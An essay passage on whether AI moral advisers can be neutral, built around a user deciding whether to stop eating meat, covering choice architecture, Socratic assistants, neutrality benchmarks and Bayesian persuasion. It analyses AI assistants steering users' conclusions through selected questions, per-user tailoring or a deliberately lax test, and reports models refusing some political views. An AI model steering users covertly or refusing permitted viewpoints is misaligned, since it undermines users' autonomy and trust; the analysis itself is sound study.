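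Their second objection is that a truly random cafeteria would sometimes display the iron-enriched food in the worst place. If Carolyn vetoes harmful layouts and randomises among the rest, she is already using her knowledge of their effects, and she might as well veto the useless ones too. A developer would face the same pressure, since no responsible company would leave it to chance whether an assistant opens a conversation with a grieving user by asking if the death was his fault. Once the company has removed such openings, it has to decide what else is bad enough to remove.

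A developer who randomises can also still predict the effect on users as a whole. With the made-up probabilities from earlier, 0.7 and 0.3, a fair coin gives Ana a 0.5 chance of giving up meat. If a million users are just like her, the expected number who give up meat is 500,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The developer can't predict what Ana will decide, but she can predict the total almost exactly, and she could have changed it by weighting the coin differently. So randomising prevents anyone from selecting Ana's conversation for its effect on her, but the developer still chooses an effect on users as a whole.

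### An assistant that knows where a conversation leads

Ivanković and Moles mention AI only in a footnote, where they say it might one day eliminate the role of choice architect. Applying their argument to AI is therefore an inference, and it suggests that AI may fill the role instead.

The defence "I have no agenda" gets weaker as an assistant gets better at predicting where its questions lead. An assistant that can't predict this is like Bill before he tries out his one layout. It controls the conversation but not the effects, so the defence is reasonable. An assistant that has learned one trick, such as ending with a summary that people tend to accept, and uses it to change their minds is like Bill afterwards. An assistant that can foresee where each way of talking to Ana would lead is like Carolyn. It may still have no agenda, but it chooses among outcomes as well as questions, and the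 defence no longer covers the outcomes it foresaw.

The assistant itself doesn't have to be to blame. Ivanković and Moles note that Carolyn would be in the same position if she were a senior official who could draw on the knowledge of expert managers and give them orders. A developer with a highly predictive assistant seems to be in that position.

Advice also makes the line between acts and omissions hard to draw. James can keep the cafeteria layout he inherits, but there is no conversation with Ana until the assistant starts one. Ivanković and Moles think their case is strongest for environments built from scratch, so it should apply well to an opening question. Questions the assistant doesn't ask are harder to judge. Asking about cruelty to a dog might have changed Ana's mind in the second conversation, but people usually blame an adviser less for failing to ask something than for asking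 something loaded. On Ivanković and Moles's view, this difference mostly disappears if the assistant knew what effect the question would have. Their view covers only omissions whose effects the assistant could foresee, which is an important limit because any conversation leaves out nearly everything.

A cafeteria has a limited number of layouts, while an assistant can say almost anything, and nobody could predict the results of every possible sentence. This counts against the comparison with Carolyn and makes even a very good assistant look like Bridget. But developers often choose between a few candidate versions. Ivanković and Moles describe a prison warden who has only two colours of paint and knows that one calms inmates and the other excites them. He is no expert on behaviour, but he can't paint the walls without choosing an effect. A developer who has tested two versions of an assistant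 and must release one is in much the same situation.

### Predicting one person

Carolyn knows that a new layout will sell more fruit, but she can't predict what the annoyed customer will have for lunch. Ivanković and Moles compare her to a casino designer who knows that most gamblers will leave poorer but not who will pull the lever next. An assistant that has talked to Ana for months, however, might be able to predict what she in particular will do.

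Knowing how each user would respond would give the adviser more control. Suppose that, of 100 users, 20 would give up meat after either conversation, 20 after neither, 50 only after the first and 10 only after the second. An adviser that has to give everyone the same conversation can get 70 people to give up meat with the first or 30 with the second. An adviser that can predict each user's response can get as many as 80 or as few as 20 by choosing a conversation for each person.

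It would also take away an excuse that Carolyn can give her customer, that one layout has to serve everybody and she had no particular plans for him. A manager who knew which customers had hemochromatosis, and could show each of them a different counter, couldn't defend showing them the iron-enriched food by pointing to its benefits for others. Similarly, an assistant that foresaw Ana's conclusion couldn't say that it had just followed what works for most people.

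Outsiders would also find the influence harder to spot. Schmidt, in *Power to Nudge*, describes critics' worry that nudges are less conspicuous than taxes or legal requirements and therefore harder for citizens to control. Everyone in the cafeteria can at least see the same counter, but two friends comparing their conversations with the AI about meat would expect differences and couldn't tell an unintended one from a deliberate one.

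### Testing for foresight

A researcher could test whether a given assistant is more like Bill or Carolyn. She could ask it to rank ten versions of a conversation about eating meat, including its developer's default and one in which it declines to discuss the subject, by how many people will decide to give up meat after each. She would then assign users to the versions at random and compare the results with the ranking. An assistant that mostly got the order right, across many moral questions, would meet the standard that Ivanković and Moles set for Carolyn. If it did no better than guessing, it really would not know how the versions differ in their effects.

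Testing predictions about individuals is harder, because once Ana has had one conversation, she can't come to the other fresh. The researcher could ask the assistant to predict which conversation is more likely to lead each user away from meat, group users by that prediction, and then randomly assign the users in each group to one of the two conversations. If the predictions were perfect, each conversation would produce more vegetarians than the other in the group where it was predicted to work better. If both groups responded alike, the assistant could predict Ana's choice no better than Carolyn can predict her customer's.

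Neither test would distinguish the two Jameses, because they foresee the same things. To do that, the researcher would have to change what the assistant expects. She could give it data suggesting that opening with animals makes people less likely to give up meat, and see whether it changes its opening. If it does, the effect was probably among its reasons for choosing that opening. If it keeps the same opening whatever the data suggest, that is some evidence that its aim is neutral, though it would still be accountable for the effect.

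This argument makes ignorance a defence, so a company might prefer not to run any of these tests. Grill suggests a reason the defence wouldn't last, which is that a designer's position changes once she has findings about behaviour, "or even just the knowledge that such knowledge exists". A developer who could find out in a week where her assistant's opening question leads, and decides not to, is no longer in Bill's position.

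## The proposal of a neutral method that works from the user's own values

If developers have to answer for the effects they can foresee, they might avoid that responsibility by letting a user like Ana supply all the moral content. The assistant would supply only a method, such as checking facts and looking for contradictions. If Ana then gave up meat, it would be because of something she already cared about, and the developer could truthfully say that the company had no view on meat to pass on.

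Two designs try to work neutrally from the user's own values. Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser works out what follows from principles that the user enters. The Socratic assistant, which Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in a 2020 paper, questions the user and leaves the answer to her. Lara developed it further in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2021).

### An adviser that applies the user's principles

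Most people have no moral theory to enter, so the artificial moral adviser can ask users what they would think is right in various situations and work out rules from their answers. Users can also pick a ready-made version. For example, someone who wants to be a good Catholic but doesn't know what that requires in a particular case could use one that a Catholic expert set up.

The advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, then this is what you ought to do." A utilitarian and a Catholic can therefore get different answers from the same software without either answer being wrong.

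The design still has some moral content of its own. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to install "moral filters" that would stop the software from, for example, advising anyone to kill or steal. They argue that liberal societies already enforce such principles on people who reject them. They also think moral relativism is indefensible. They see the user-led version as a first step, and hope the software will become "a moral adviser and perhaps even persuader".

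Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) object in *Artificial Moral Advisors* that any set of filters privileges some moral principles over others. For instance, a filter against racial discrimination could block a user who wants to favour minority-owned businesses. Even the filter against killing people is contestable in a way that matters to Ana's question, because it leaves out animals, and some vegans think killing a chicken is seriously wrong too.

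Suppose the adviser handles Ana's Sunday dinner by giving each of three options a score out of ten for both things she says she cares about.

| Dinner | Animals | Family |
|---|---|---|
| Stew with ordinary meat | 1 | 10 |
| Stew with meat from a better farm | 5 | 9 |
| Bean stew | 10 | 4 |

Giubilini and Savulescu give no formula, but a weighted average is the simplest. If *w* is the weight Ana puts on animals and 1 − *w* the weight she puts on family, the ordinary stew scores 10 − 9*w*, the better farm 9 − 4*w* and the beans 4 + 6*w*. The ordinary stew scores highest if *w* is below 0.2, the better farm if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and the beans if it is above 0.5. The software can do this arithmetic, but Ana has to supply *w*.

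Lara objects that a user could supply her values without any reflection. She then only has to accept or reject the advice, and she needn't understand how the software got from her values to its recommendation. He also expects people to be less willing to reconsider their values once a seemingly reliable computer has based its advice on them.

Giubilini and Savulescu expect surprising advice to have the opposite effect. Someone who enters utilitarian principles and is advised to give half her income to charity might decide to give a third instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian. Experiments on how people respond to AI advice bear on which of these reactions is more common.

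### A questioner that applies rules of reasoning

A user of the Socratic assistant, which Lara calls SocrAI, first proposes a tentative answer. The assistant then looks for flaws in it, and she defends or revises the answer. The process is meant to make her better at deciding on her own.

Lara distinguishes substantive values, which concern what is good or right, from procedural values, which concern how to reason. Developers would program only the procedural ones, and he thinks this would secure "axiological neutrality", or neutrality about values. Under his rules, the user should:

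- get the relevant facts right
- use moral concepts precisely
- argue without fallacies or contradictions
- know what the main ethical theories say about her question
- understand how the other people involved think and feel.

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) quotes sample questions from the 2020 paper, such as "Is this your last reason?" and "Are you aware that both assertions are contradictory?"

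Lara added the rule about other people in 2021 and saw that it might bring in a substantive value. He therefore asks only for "cognitive" empathy, which means working out what someone feels without necessarily wanting to help. The assistant could use virtual reality to show the user a situation from another person's position.

He also proposes safeguards against other kinds of influence. The assistant should aim only to improve intellectual skills. It should have no human or animal form, because people become attached to companion robots. Developers should avoid "affective computing", by which he means techniques for imitating the user's emotions. A user who feels an emotional affinity with a machine may depend on it or be easier to manipulate. The user should also be able to pause at any time and ask where the assistant's information comes from and why she should trust it.

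Lara denies that this neutrality would make every moral view equally acceptable. He thinks that requiring only consistency, precision and evidence would rule out many widely accepted moral positions. Several incompatible ones would remain, and the assistant should present as many of them as it can. So he isn't promising that the assistant would be neutral in its effects. A view that depends on a factual mistake should lose supporters when the assistant points out the mistake, and few people would call that bias.

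### Rules that some people rank lower

The safeguards deal with charm and untraceable sources, but the rules are themselves values, and some people care about them less than Lara does.

Checking a user's values for consistency is not always neutral. Liu and colleagues argue that people need to change their moral priorities between contexts to cope with new situations. They think this fits moral particularism, the view that a feature which matters in one case may matter differently, or not at all, in another. A particularist can change her priorities this way without contradicting herself. If the assistant asks why she would protect a dog but eat a chicken, she can say that the cases differ, even if she can't state a principle that separates them. An assistant that keeps asking for the principle is siding against particularism.

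*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) raises a more practical worry, that people may be able to keep high standards partly because they are free to fall short of them. If an assistant pointed out every lapse, they might lower their standards instead of improving their behaviour. Ana, for example, could become consistent by deciding that animal suffering doesn't matter much.

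Impartiality is even more contentious. Lara says that moral values must be justifiable from an impersonal perspective that gives equal consideration to everyone's beliefs and interests. Someone who thinks that morality begins with devotion to family may not accept this. Lara could rightly reply that an impersonal justification can allow everybody to favour their own grandmother, but this person would then have to justify a preference that they think needs no justification.

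It also isn't clear who "everyone" includes. The developer has to choose whether the virtual reality can put Ana in the position of a hen in a crowded shed, or can show her only how her grandmother would feel about a refused stew. In making that choice, the developer decides whether to treat the hen's perspective as relevant, but whether hens count, and how much, is close to what Ana is asking.

Views about emotion cause a similar problem. Giubilini and Savulescu suggest that technology could warn users about emotional states that might distort their judgment. They regard disgust as an unreliable guide to what is wrong, though they note that the bioethicist Leon Kass treats it as a moral reason in itself. Ana's horror at the sheds could count as a bias or as evidence, and so could her reaction to refusing the stew.

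Lara admits that only people who at least partly share Socrates's belief in the examined life will want to use his assistant. This excludes the man who thinks doubting his pastor is a sin.

### Which inconsistency to expose

Even people who accept all of Lara's rules can disagree about what the assistant should ask next. Suppose it finds that Ana is inclined to believe four things:

1. It is wrong to make an animal suffer for a minor benefit.
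2. Buying meat for the stew makes an animal suffer.
3. What Ana gets from using meat in the stew is a minor benefit.
4. It is not wrong to buy meat for the stew.

These can't all be true, but any three can. Ana has to give up at least one, and logic doesn't determine which. If the assistant asks what the stew means to her, she may give up the third. If it asks how much difference one shopper makes, she may give up the second. If it describes the sheds, she may give up the fourth. The rules allow the assistant to do any of these.

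Lara's assistant also looks for flaws in whichever answer the user proposes first, whether Ana starts by saying that the stew is probably fine or that it is probably wrong. Lara expects such questioning to lead many people to abandon their earlier beliefs. If he is right, the assistant would tend to push people away from their first answer, unless it questioned the opposite answer just as hard.

The assistant would also learn its own tactics. In Lara's example, it discovers that a user becomes more precise if it follows his argument to the end without pointing out his inaccuracies. Lara sees no danger in this, because the assistant aims at better arguments and not at any particular conclusion. But a tactic that improves someone's arguments can also change what he concludes, and rewarding the assistant only for better arguments wouldn't discourage this. The user might also stop before the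 end of the argument, with his mistakes still uncorrected.

Landes and colleagues show that wording matters too. They distinguish "authority machines", which give advice for users to follow, from "inspiration machines", which help users make up their own minds. A question can do either. For example, "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" is a recommendation phrased as a question. A statement can also prompt reflection if the user treats it as something to test. Landes and colleagues call the design of an adviser "not neutral" because it affects whether users defer to it or think for themselves.

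They still favour the Socratic design, but their example of an open-ended question is "why might you choose the vegan pizza over the steak?" Although this doesn't tell anyone what to order, it asks only for reasons to choose the pizza.

Their measure of success also has moral content. They want advisers to improve people's moral motivation, which they take to include considering other people's interests, sometimes to one's own disadvantage. Most moral traditions would approve, but a developer who trained an assistant to achieve this would be supplying a moral goal as well as a method.

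O'Neill and colleagues doubt that any adviser could be fully personal, because decisions by designers, companies and standards bodies shape it before anyone uses it. The user can take an active part and stop whenever she likes, but she can't inspect most of these decisions, so she may not notice when the adviser is promoting someone else's values.

One of their examples is very close to Ana's case. Flora is visiting her grandmother, who has lovingly cooked her a chicken. Flora has regretted ignoring the cook's feelings on similar occasions, so her assistant reminds her to think about them. This seems helpful and relies on her own values. But suppose she has also regretted eating chicken after reading about factory farms. A reminder of that would rely on her own values just as much, and might lead her to refuse the meal.

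### When the user's values are under-defined

Perhaps a better assistant could find out which reminder reflects what Flora values most. This assumes that there is a fact about what she values most, which Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* gives a reason to doubt. Her values may be under-defined in his sense, so that ideal reflection could leave her undecided or lead her to different answers if she repeated it.

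Gloor compares this to wanting to be athletically fit. One person may train for marathons and another for sprints, and neither has misunderstood what fitness is. A coach might have a client who wants to be fit but has no preference between the two. The coach can promise to work only from her goal, but that goal leaves open whether she should start with a long run or a short one. If she comes to love whatever she practises, the coach's choice may determine what she ends up wanting.

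In the dinner example, suppose that honest reflection could leave Ana with any value of *w* between 0.4 and 0.6. Some values in that range favor the better farm and others favor the beans. Ana could reasonably call any of them her own, so the adviser would have no basis for choosing between the two options. If the range were 0.6 to 0.8, every value in it would favor the beans. Gloor likewise says that under-defined values often make no practical difference.

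Liu and colleagues offer some psychological support. They argue that people construct their moral preferences to suit the situation they are in, so a user is never free of bias and able to enter her true values. Ana might give a *w* of 0.6 after watching a film about farms and 0.4 after Sunday lunch. This variation is a serious problem for anyone setting up the 2018 adviser, but it is weaker evidence for Gloor's claim, because judgments that vary from day to day might still converge after long reflection.

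The Socratic assistant doesn't need Ana to enter a number, but it has the same difficulty. Ana might become someone who gives up the stew or someone who keeps it, and either could be consistent, precise and well informed. Both would satisfy Lara's rules, so the rules can't determine which one the assistant should help her become.

The assistant also has to decide how long to keep questioning her. Gloor contrasts open-minded reflection, in which people put off forming convictions while they learn more, with conservative reflection, in which they protect some of the convictions they already have. He thinks neither is best for everyone. At some point a person has to commit, since more information may never settle the matter. An assistant that always asks for another reason favours open-minded reflection, and if it talks someone out of a conviction she was entitled to keep, Gloor would count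 that as a loss.

He doesn't think under-defined values are always bad, though. He objects only when people would have reflected differently if they had known. So the assistant could tell Ana that thoughtful people with her starting points might reach either answer, and that she may have to choose an answer instead of discovering one. It should say "may", because a moral realist would insist there is an answer to discover.

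### Thin rules, openly declared

Defenders of a neutral method can accept much of this and still reply that their rules are thin, meaning that they assume very little about what is good or right. G. Owen Schaefer and Julian Savulescu, whose work Lara draws on, argue that skills such as logic and factual competence improve people's moral decisions whatever values they start with. A vegan and a cattle farmer both want to get their facts right and avoid contradicting themselves, and even the man who obeys his pastor wants to know what the pastor said.

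Developers can also publish the rules. Users who reject them can go elsewhere, and the rest can complain if the assistant breaks them. This makes a declared method very different from a script that an animal charity falsely presents as impartial.

The reply works well against the charge that procedural rules are just another partisan morality. But the less a rule assumes, the less it settles. Almost everyone accepts the rule that we shouldn't contradict ourselves, but it leaves Ana four beliefs she could give up. A rule that gave a hen's interests the same weight as a person's would narrow her options much more, but far fewer people would accept it. A developer who wants rules that nearly everybody shares will have to choose many of the AI's questions on some other basis.

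Publishing the rules doesn't reveal those choices either. The assistant could do better by showing Ana all four statements at once and letting her decide which to examine. But it would still have picked those four, and it could instead have started with four about dogs and chickens.

### Ana's weekdays and her Sundays

Applied to Ana's question, the rules settle some things and leave others open:

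| Rule | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Where her meat comes from, and whether she can eat well without it | How sure she must be that her purchases make a difference |
| Concepts | That avoiding meat from crowded sheds is different from giving up meat | How large a benefit must be before it stops being minor |
| Logic | That she can't keep all four beliefs | Which one to give up |
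| Empathy | What refusing the stew would mean to her grandmother | How much that matters compared with the animals |

The clearest result comes from a fact that neither of Ana's original conversations brought up, which is that she eats meat most days but cooks the stew only on Sundays. If her grandmother is her one strong reason for eating meat, that reason doesn't apply to a chicken sandwich on Tuesday. If she also believes that it is wrong to make animals suffer for a minor benefit, and that buying the sandwich does this, she should stop buying it or find another reason to. A developer with no opinion about meat could build an assistant that pointed this out, and Ana would probably be glad to know.

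She could keep the Sunday stew as it is because it matters to her and her grandmother, or make it with beans for the animals' sake. Either decision could satisfy all the rules. The assistant could next ask her about her grandmother's feelings or about the hen's, and the rules don't determine which.

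## The view that neutrality comes in degrees

Even if no rule picks a neutral next question for Ana, some questions may be more neutral than others. Fisher and colleagues defend this view of political neutrality by citing Raz's remark about degrees of neutrality. Raz goes on to say that "one can deviate from complete neutrality to a greater or lesser extent".

The remark may even fit Iwasa's reading, on which Raz denies that a state can approximate neutrality. Raz defines neutrality as helping or hindering the parties to an equal degree, and doing so because the effect is equal. Help comes in amounts, so if the baseline is sending nothing, a country that sends one army ten trucks and the other nine seems closer to neutral than one that sends ten and none. But Raz sees no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another.

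### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight techniques and give each a short formal definition. Four apply to a single answer:

- *Refusal*: the system returns nothing.
- *Avoidance*: the answer differs in meaning from a direct answer by more than some threshold. If a user asks what share of the budget should go to schools, the system might reply that schools teach children aged 5 to 18.
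- *Reasonable pluralism*: the answer consists of all the reasonable viewpoints.
- *Labelled bias* (they call it "output transparency"): the answer can take a side but comes with a description of its bias.

Three apply to a whole system, and the last applies to all the systems in use:

- *Uniform treatment*: the system answers a question in about the same way whatever it knows about the user. It also treats similar topics alike, for example by using the same tone about Trump and Obama.
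- *Matching*: each user gets a system that shares their bias. Fisher and colleagues compare this to a therapist who repeats a client's thoughts back.
- *Disclosure*: the system comes with a description of its overall bias, perhaps as a "political nutrition label" that shows where it leans and what might have caused this.
- *Diversity*: different systems' answers to the same question vary by more than some threshold.

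They then rate each technique on five characteristics.

| Technique | Useful | Safe | Clear | Fair | User control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Avoidance | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reasonable pluralism | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled bias | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Uniform treatment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Matching | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
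| Disclosure | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Diversity | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Fisher and colleagues use "fair" to mean treating all viewpoints impartially, and they measure how close a system comes to true neutrality by how fair it is. By that measure, labelled bias, matching and disclosure don't approximate neutrality at all. They may still be worth having. Readers are better off knowing which party a newspaper supports, for example, even though disclosing it doesn't make the newspaper less partisan.

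Uniform treatment gets the most yeses, four out of five, but Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that a uniform system can still give biased answers. For example, an assistant that told every user that eating meat is wrong would satisfy the definition.

Refusal is fair only if the system refuses both sides. *POW* (2025), a study of which political positions language models will argue for, found that most of the models it audited wouldn't or couldn't present authoritarian views, or views that combine right-wing economics with social liberalism, but most would present fairly extreme left-liberal views. Each refusal might look neutral to the user who receives it, but together the refusals favor one side.

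The definition of diversity also leaves out how many people use each system. Ten assistants that give very different answers about meat would count as diverse even if nine in ten users consulted the same one.

### The 2025 test

Fisher and colleagues tested ten language models and focused on four, all since replaced by newer models. They wrote a decision tree for choosing among the single-answer techniques and used it to decide how a model should respond to each kind of question. GPT-4o then labelled the models' responses. The table shows how often each of the four models responded as the researchers wanted.

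| Questions | Desired response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44 on how to vote | Direct answer | 89% | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| 150 on political opinions | Several viewpoints | 99% | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| 30 harmful requests | Refusal | 100% | 93% | 70% | 17% |
| 48 on universal rights | Direct answer | 65% | 8% | 65% | 21% |
| 17 conspiracy theories, raised in bad faith | Refusal or avoidance | 0% | 18% | 0% | 76% |

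On political opinions, the models mostly did what the researchers hoped, although R1 took a side without saying so in 21 percent of its answers. The last two rows are less reliable. Two people checked 15 responses of each type and agreed with GPT-4o's labels 75 percent of the time overall, but only 50 percent on universal rights and 59 percent on bad-faith conspiracy questions. GPT-4o also labelled its own responses, which may have improved its results.

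The results on rights also depend heavily on which response the researchers desired, a choice they call subjective. Claude offered several viewpoints on 69 percent of these questions. The researchers counted this as a failure because the questions came from the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which they treated as beyond debate. Their example of a question without a live debate is whether we should have slavery, and few people would want an assistant to give both sides of that. But the Declaration also includes a right to paid holidays, which plenty of people reject.

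### Three ways to answer Ana

Under reasonable pluralism, the assistant might give Ana the case for veganism, for buying from better farms, and for eating as she does now. This is better than either of her original conversations, each of which tested only one side. But the definition requires only that every reasonable view appear, so a page about the sheds and one line about family meals would satisfy it.

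Fisher and colleagues' instructions for labelling responses include an example of labelled bias that fits Ana's question: "As a vegan, I do not think it is right to eat meat." An AI system isn't a vegan, but it could tell Ana that its answer gives a lot of weight to animals. She would then know which way to correct for the bias, but not by how much. Fisher and colleagues also cite research in which biased models influenced people's political decisions even when those people knew about the bias.

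Matching would give a vegan a vegan assistant and a cattle farmer one that approves of farming. It is harder to apply to Ana, whose habits and feelings conflict. A system matched to her habits would defend the stew, and one matched to her feelings would recommend beans. Matching makes more sense for someone who has already decided and wants help carrying it out.

### The judgments behind each technique

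Each of these techniques requires someone to first make a judgment that the technique doesn't supply. For pluralism, someone must decide which views are reasonable. Fisher and colleagues take the idea from Rawls, who they say left "reasonable" vague on purpose.

A developer who includes too few views hides some from the user, but including too many creates *false balance*, presenting a poorly supported view as if it were as credible as its rivals. If the assistant told Ana only that some people think chickens feel pain and others don't, she would get the wrong idea about the evidence. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which used language models to judge the neutrality of encyclopedia articles, tries to prevent this by defining a neutral article as one that presents significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and avoids exaggerating fringe views.

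A developer who wants an answer to represent views proportionally has to decide what the proportions should be based on. She can go by the evidence on whether chickens feel pain, but evidence can't settle whether their pain matters more than a family custom, so there she might go by how many people hold each view. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, describe a rule of this kind as one defensible choice. If an answer has room for *k* positions, the rule guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population. The rule doesn't require anyone to judge which arguments are good, but it can leave out small minorities, as it could have left out the first opponents of slavery. If one person in fifty is a vegan and the answer has room for four positions, vegans have no guaranteed place, and Ana might not hear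 the strictest answer to her question.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the results of tests of pluralism depend on who proposed the viewpoints, who judged them defensible, and what happened when the judges disagreed. Organisers of citizens' assemblies face a similar problem when they choose briefing materials.

For avoidance, somebody has to decide how far an evasive answer must be from a direct one, but even a distant answer can favour a side. Telling Ana how young chickens are when farmers slaughter them doesn't answer her question, but it pushes her towards giving up meat. A recipe for bean stew is even further from an answer and might push her the same way.

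Uniform treatment requires deciding which users to treat alike. Someone recovering from anorexia who asks about cutting out meat probably shouldn't get the same reply as Ana. A developer who accepts this has to decide which other differences matter. A user's existing opinion seems like a poor reason to leave out opposing views, but *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) found that models cover fewer viewpoints once users reveal what they believe.

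### Settling the judgments in advance

A defender of approximation can reply that somebody has to make these judgments anyway, and that making them once, in public and for all topics, steers people less than making them again in each conversation. Suppose a developer decides that the assistant will include any view that at least a tenth of the population holds. This rule will help the views she likes on some topics and hurt them on others, so it is a poor way to promote a particular view, such as vegetarianism. Users can also read the rule and complain when the assistant breaks it.

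Fisher and colleagues similarly call a fixed procedure, such as their decision tree, transparent and reproducible. They admit that it is also rigid and can carry its designers' biases. As an alternative, they offer a flexible process that learns from users' preferences. This process handles unusual questions better but may favour the majority.

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, test whether people can apply a fixed standard consistently. Their company, Forum AI, interviewed experts and turned their reasoning into written standards for judging AI answers about the news. When two other experts applied the neutrality standard, their agreement was 0.72 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is encouraging, although Forum AI evaluates AI systems and so has an interest in the result. But two experts could also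 agree because they applied the same standard, even if that standard favoured one side. When Forum AI's experts can't resolve a disagreement, a majority vote decides.

A published standard may also have less influence than it seems to. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* reports that when models judged a sample of articles again without the paper's definition of neutrality in their instructions, about 86 percent of the ratings stayed exactly the same. Perhaps the models already used a similar definition, but then the ratings depended mostly on a built-in standard that nobody had published.

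Whether a fixed rule steers less also depends on whether we measure the effect on each person or the net effect across all users. Suppose fresh judgments change each user's chance of giving up meat by 10 percentage points, raising it as often as lowering it. Across a million users, these changes roughly cancel out. A fixed rule that raises everyone's chance by 2 points affects each person much less, but it produces about 20,000 extra vegetarians.

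If one model makes all the judgments, they would probably lean the same way, so it is doubtful that they would cancel out. If each raised the chance by 10 points, the total would be 100,000, and the fixed rule would be better on both counts. So the reply is fairly strong for a single widely used assistant, if the developer looks for the rule's lean and corrects it.

### When the measures disagree

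Choosing a rule in public still doesn't show which rule is more neutral. Refusing to answer Ana and giving her every reasonable view are both on Fisher and colleagues' list of approximations to neutrality, but an assistant that moves towards one moves away from the other.

Measures of neutrality can conflict in practice too. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the range of public viewpoints a model's answers represent, using 60 questions, eight models and 1,208 people chosen to represent the US population. The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, so even the best left out much of the range. According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the study also found that models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral, a moderate negative correlation.

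Even a single idea of neutrality can give conflicting results. Iwasa imagines three people who want −4, 1 and 6 units of some good. No amount is equally far from what all three want. He points out that a state could approximate neutrality by supplying 1,000 units, which is 1,004, 999 and 994 away from their wishes. Those distances are nearly equal in proportion, but the largest difference between them is 10, compared with 5 if the state supplies 1 unit. Supplying 1,000 units, which none of the three wants, is therefore more neutral than supplying 1 if we compare the distances by ratio, but less neutral if we compare them by subtraction.

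Stray and colleagues avoid this kind of useless neutrality by requiring approval as well as equality. They first rule out any response if another would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Of the remaining responses, the most neutral is the one that the two sides approve of most equally. To test this, they had 7,434 Americans rate responses to questions about 20 political issues without knowing which model wrote each response. The "balanced" responses gave each side a short paragraph and then acknowledged reasonable disagreement.

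| Response | Average approval, conservative side | Average approval, liberal side | Share of issues where it was most neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

Grok's averages were as close together as the balanced response's, but it leaned liberal on some issues, such as abortion, and conservative on others, such as deportation. It was neutral only when all the topics were taken together, which wouldn't help someone who asked about one of them.

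Some participants objected to balance itself. One who read a balanced answer about school vouchers wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin". On abortion, conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced response than for one that took their side. Stray and colleagues attribute large drops like this to people's dislike of seeing the other side at all. The complaint is sometimes justified, but we can't tell when from approval ratings, because someone who wrongly thinks a question is settled would rate a balanced answer as low as someone who is right.

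An answer can also win approval and still influence people, and Stray and colleagues want to allow this. They argue that an AI that never persuaded anyone would have to hide the facts most likely to change people's minds. But their participants reported which side they were on, whereas Ana hasn't chosen one. Vegans and farmers could approve equally of an answer that moves most undecided people towards veganism.

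Dai and Xiao would keep all the conflicting measures, because each reflects a different view of what neutrality is. They compare neutrality with fairness in algorithms, where no system can fully satisfy three common standards at once except in special cases. Researchers who allowed small deviations found many systems that nearly satisfied all three. This gives some hope that an assistant could also come close on several measures of neutrality, such as uniform treatment and pluralism. Some pairs of measures can't be combined this way, since an answer can't be both nearly empty and nearly complete.

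"More neutral" can still mean something when measures of neutrality conflict. Jacksonville in Florida covers far more land than Paris but has fewer people, so which is bigger depends on whether we measure area or population. Both are bigger than a village on either measure. A conversation that puts the best case for each of Ana's options and tests them all is more neutral than one that tests only her reasons for eating meat. It covers more views, treats them more alike, and would probably get more equal approval from vegans and farmers. But suppose one version of that better conversation starts with the sheds and another starts with her grandmother. They cover the same views and might get equal approval from both sides, so they could score equally on these measures even if Ana would reach a different conclusion after each.

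## How far true statements alone can steer a conclusion

The assistant tells Ana nothing false, whichever opening she gets. A developer could argue that nobody should ask for more, because if Ana hears only true things and reasons well about them, it was the evidence that changed her mind.

Economists have worked out how far someone can steer a conclusion with true statements alone. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but the law requires him to report everything he finds. The judge knows his strategy. She is also a *Bayesian*, meaning that she revises her credences (her degrees of confidence, from 0 to 1) exactly as probability theory requires. She knows that only 30 percent of defendants are guilty, yet she convicts 60 percent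 of all defendants.

### A lax test

The same numbers apply to Ana's case. Suppose she has decided that eating meat is wrong if chickens in large sheds suffer badly, and fine if they don't. Her credence that they suffer badly, and so that eating meat is wrong, is 0.3. She thinks giving up meat unnecessarily would be as bad a mistake as continuing to eat it when it is wrong, so she will stop eating it once her credence reaches 0.5.

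An animal charity built Ana's assistant and wants her to stop. The charity can choose one test of whether the chickens suffer, but the assistant has to tell her how the test works and what it found. With no test, her credence that they suffer stays at 0.3 and she never stops. With a perfect test, she stops if and only if the chickens suffer, so the probability that she stops is 0.3.

The charity can do better with a lax test, which counts many kinds of behaviour as signs of distress. If the chickens suffer, it always finds signs. If they don't, it still finds signs three times in seven. Then:

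1. The chance that the chickens suffer and the test finds signs is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3.
2. The chance that they don't suffer and it finds signs anyway is 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3.
3. So the chance that it finds signs is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.
4. If it does, Ana's credence becomes 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5, and she stops.
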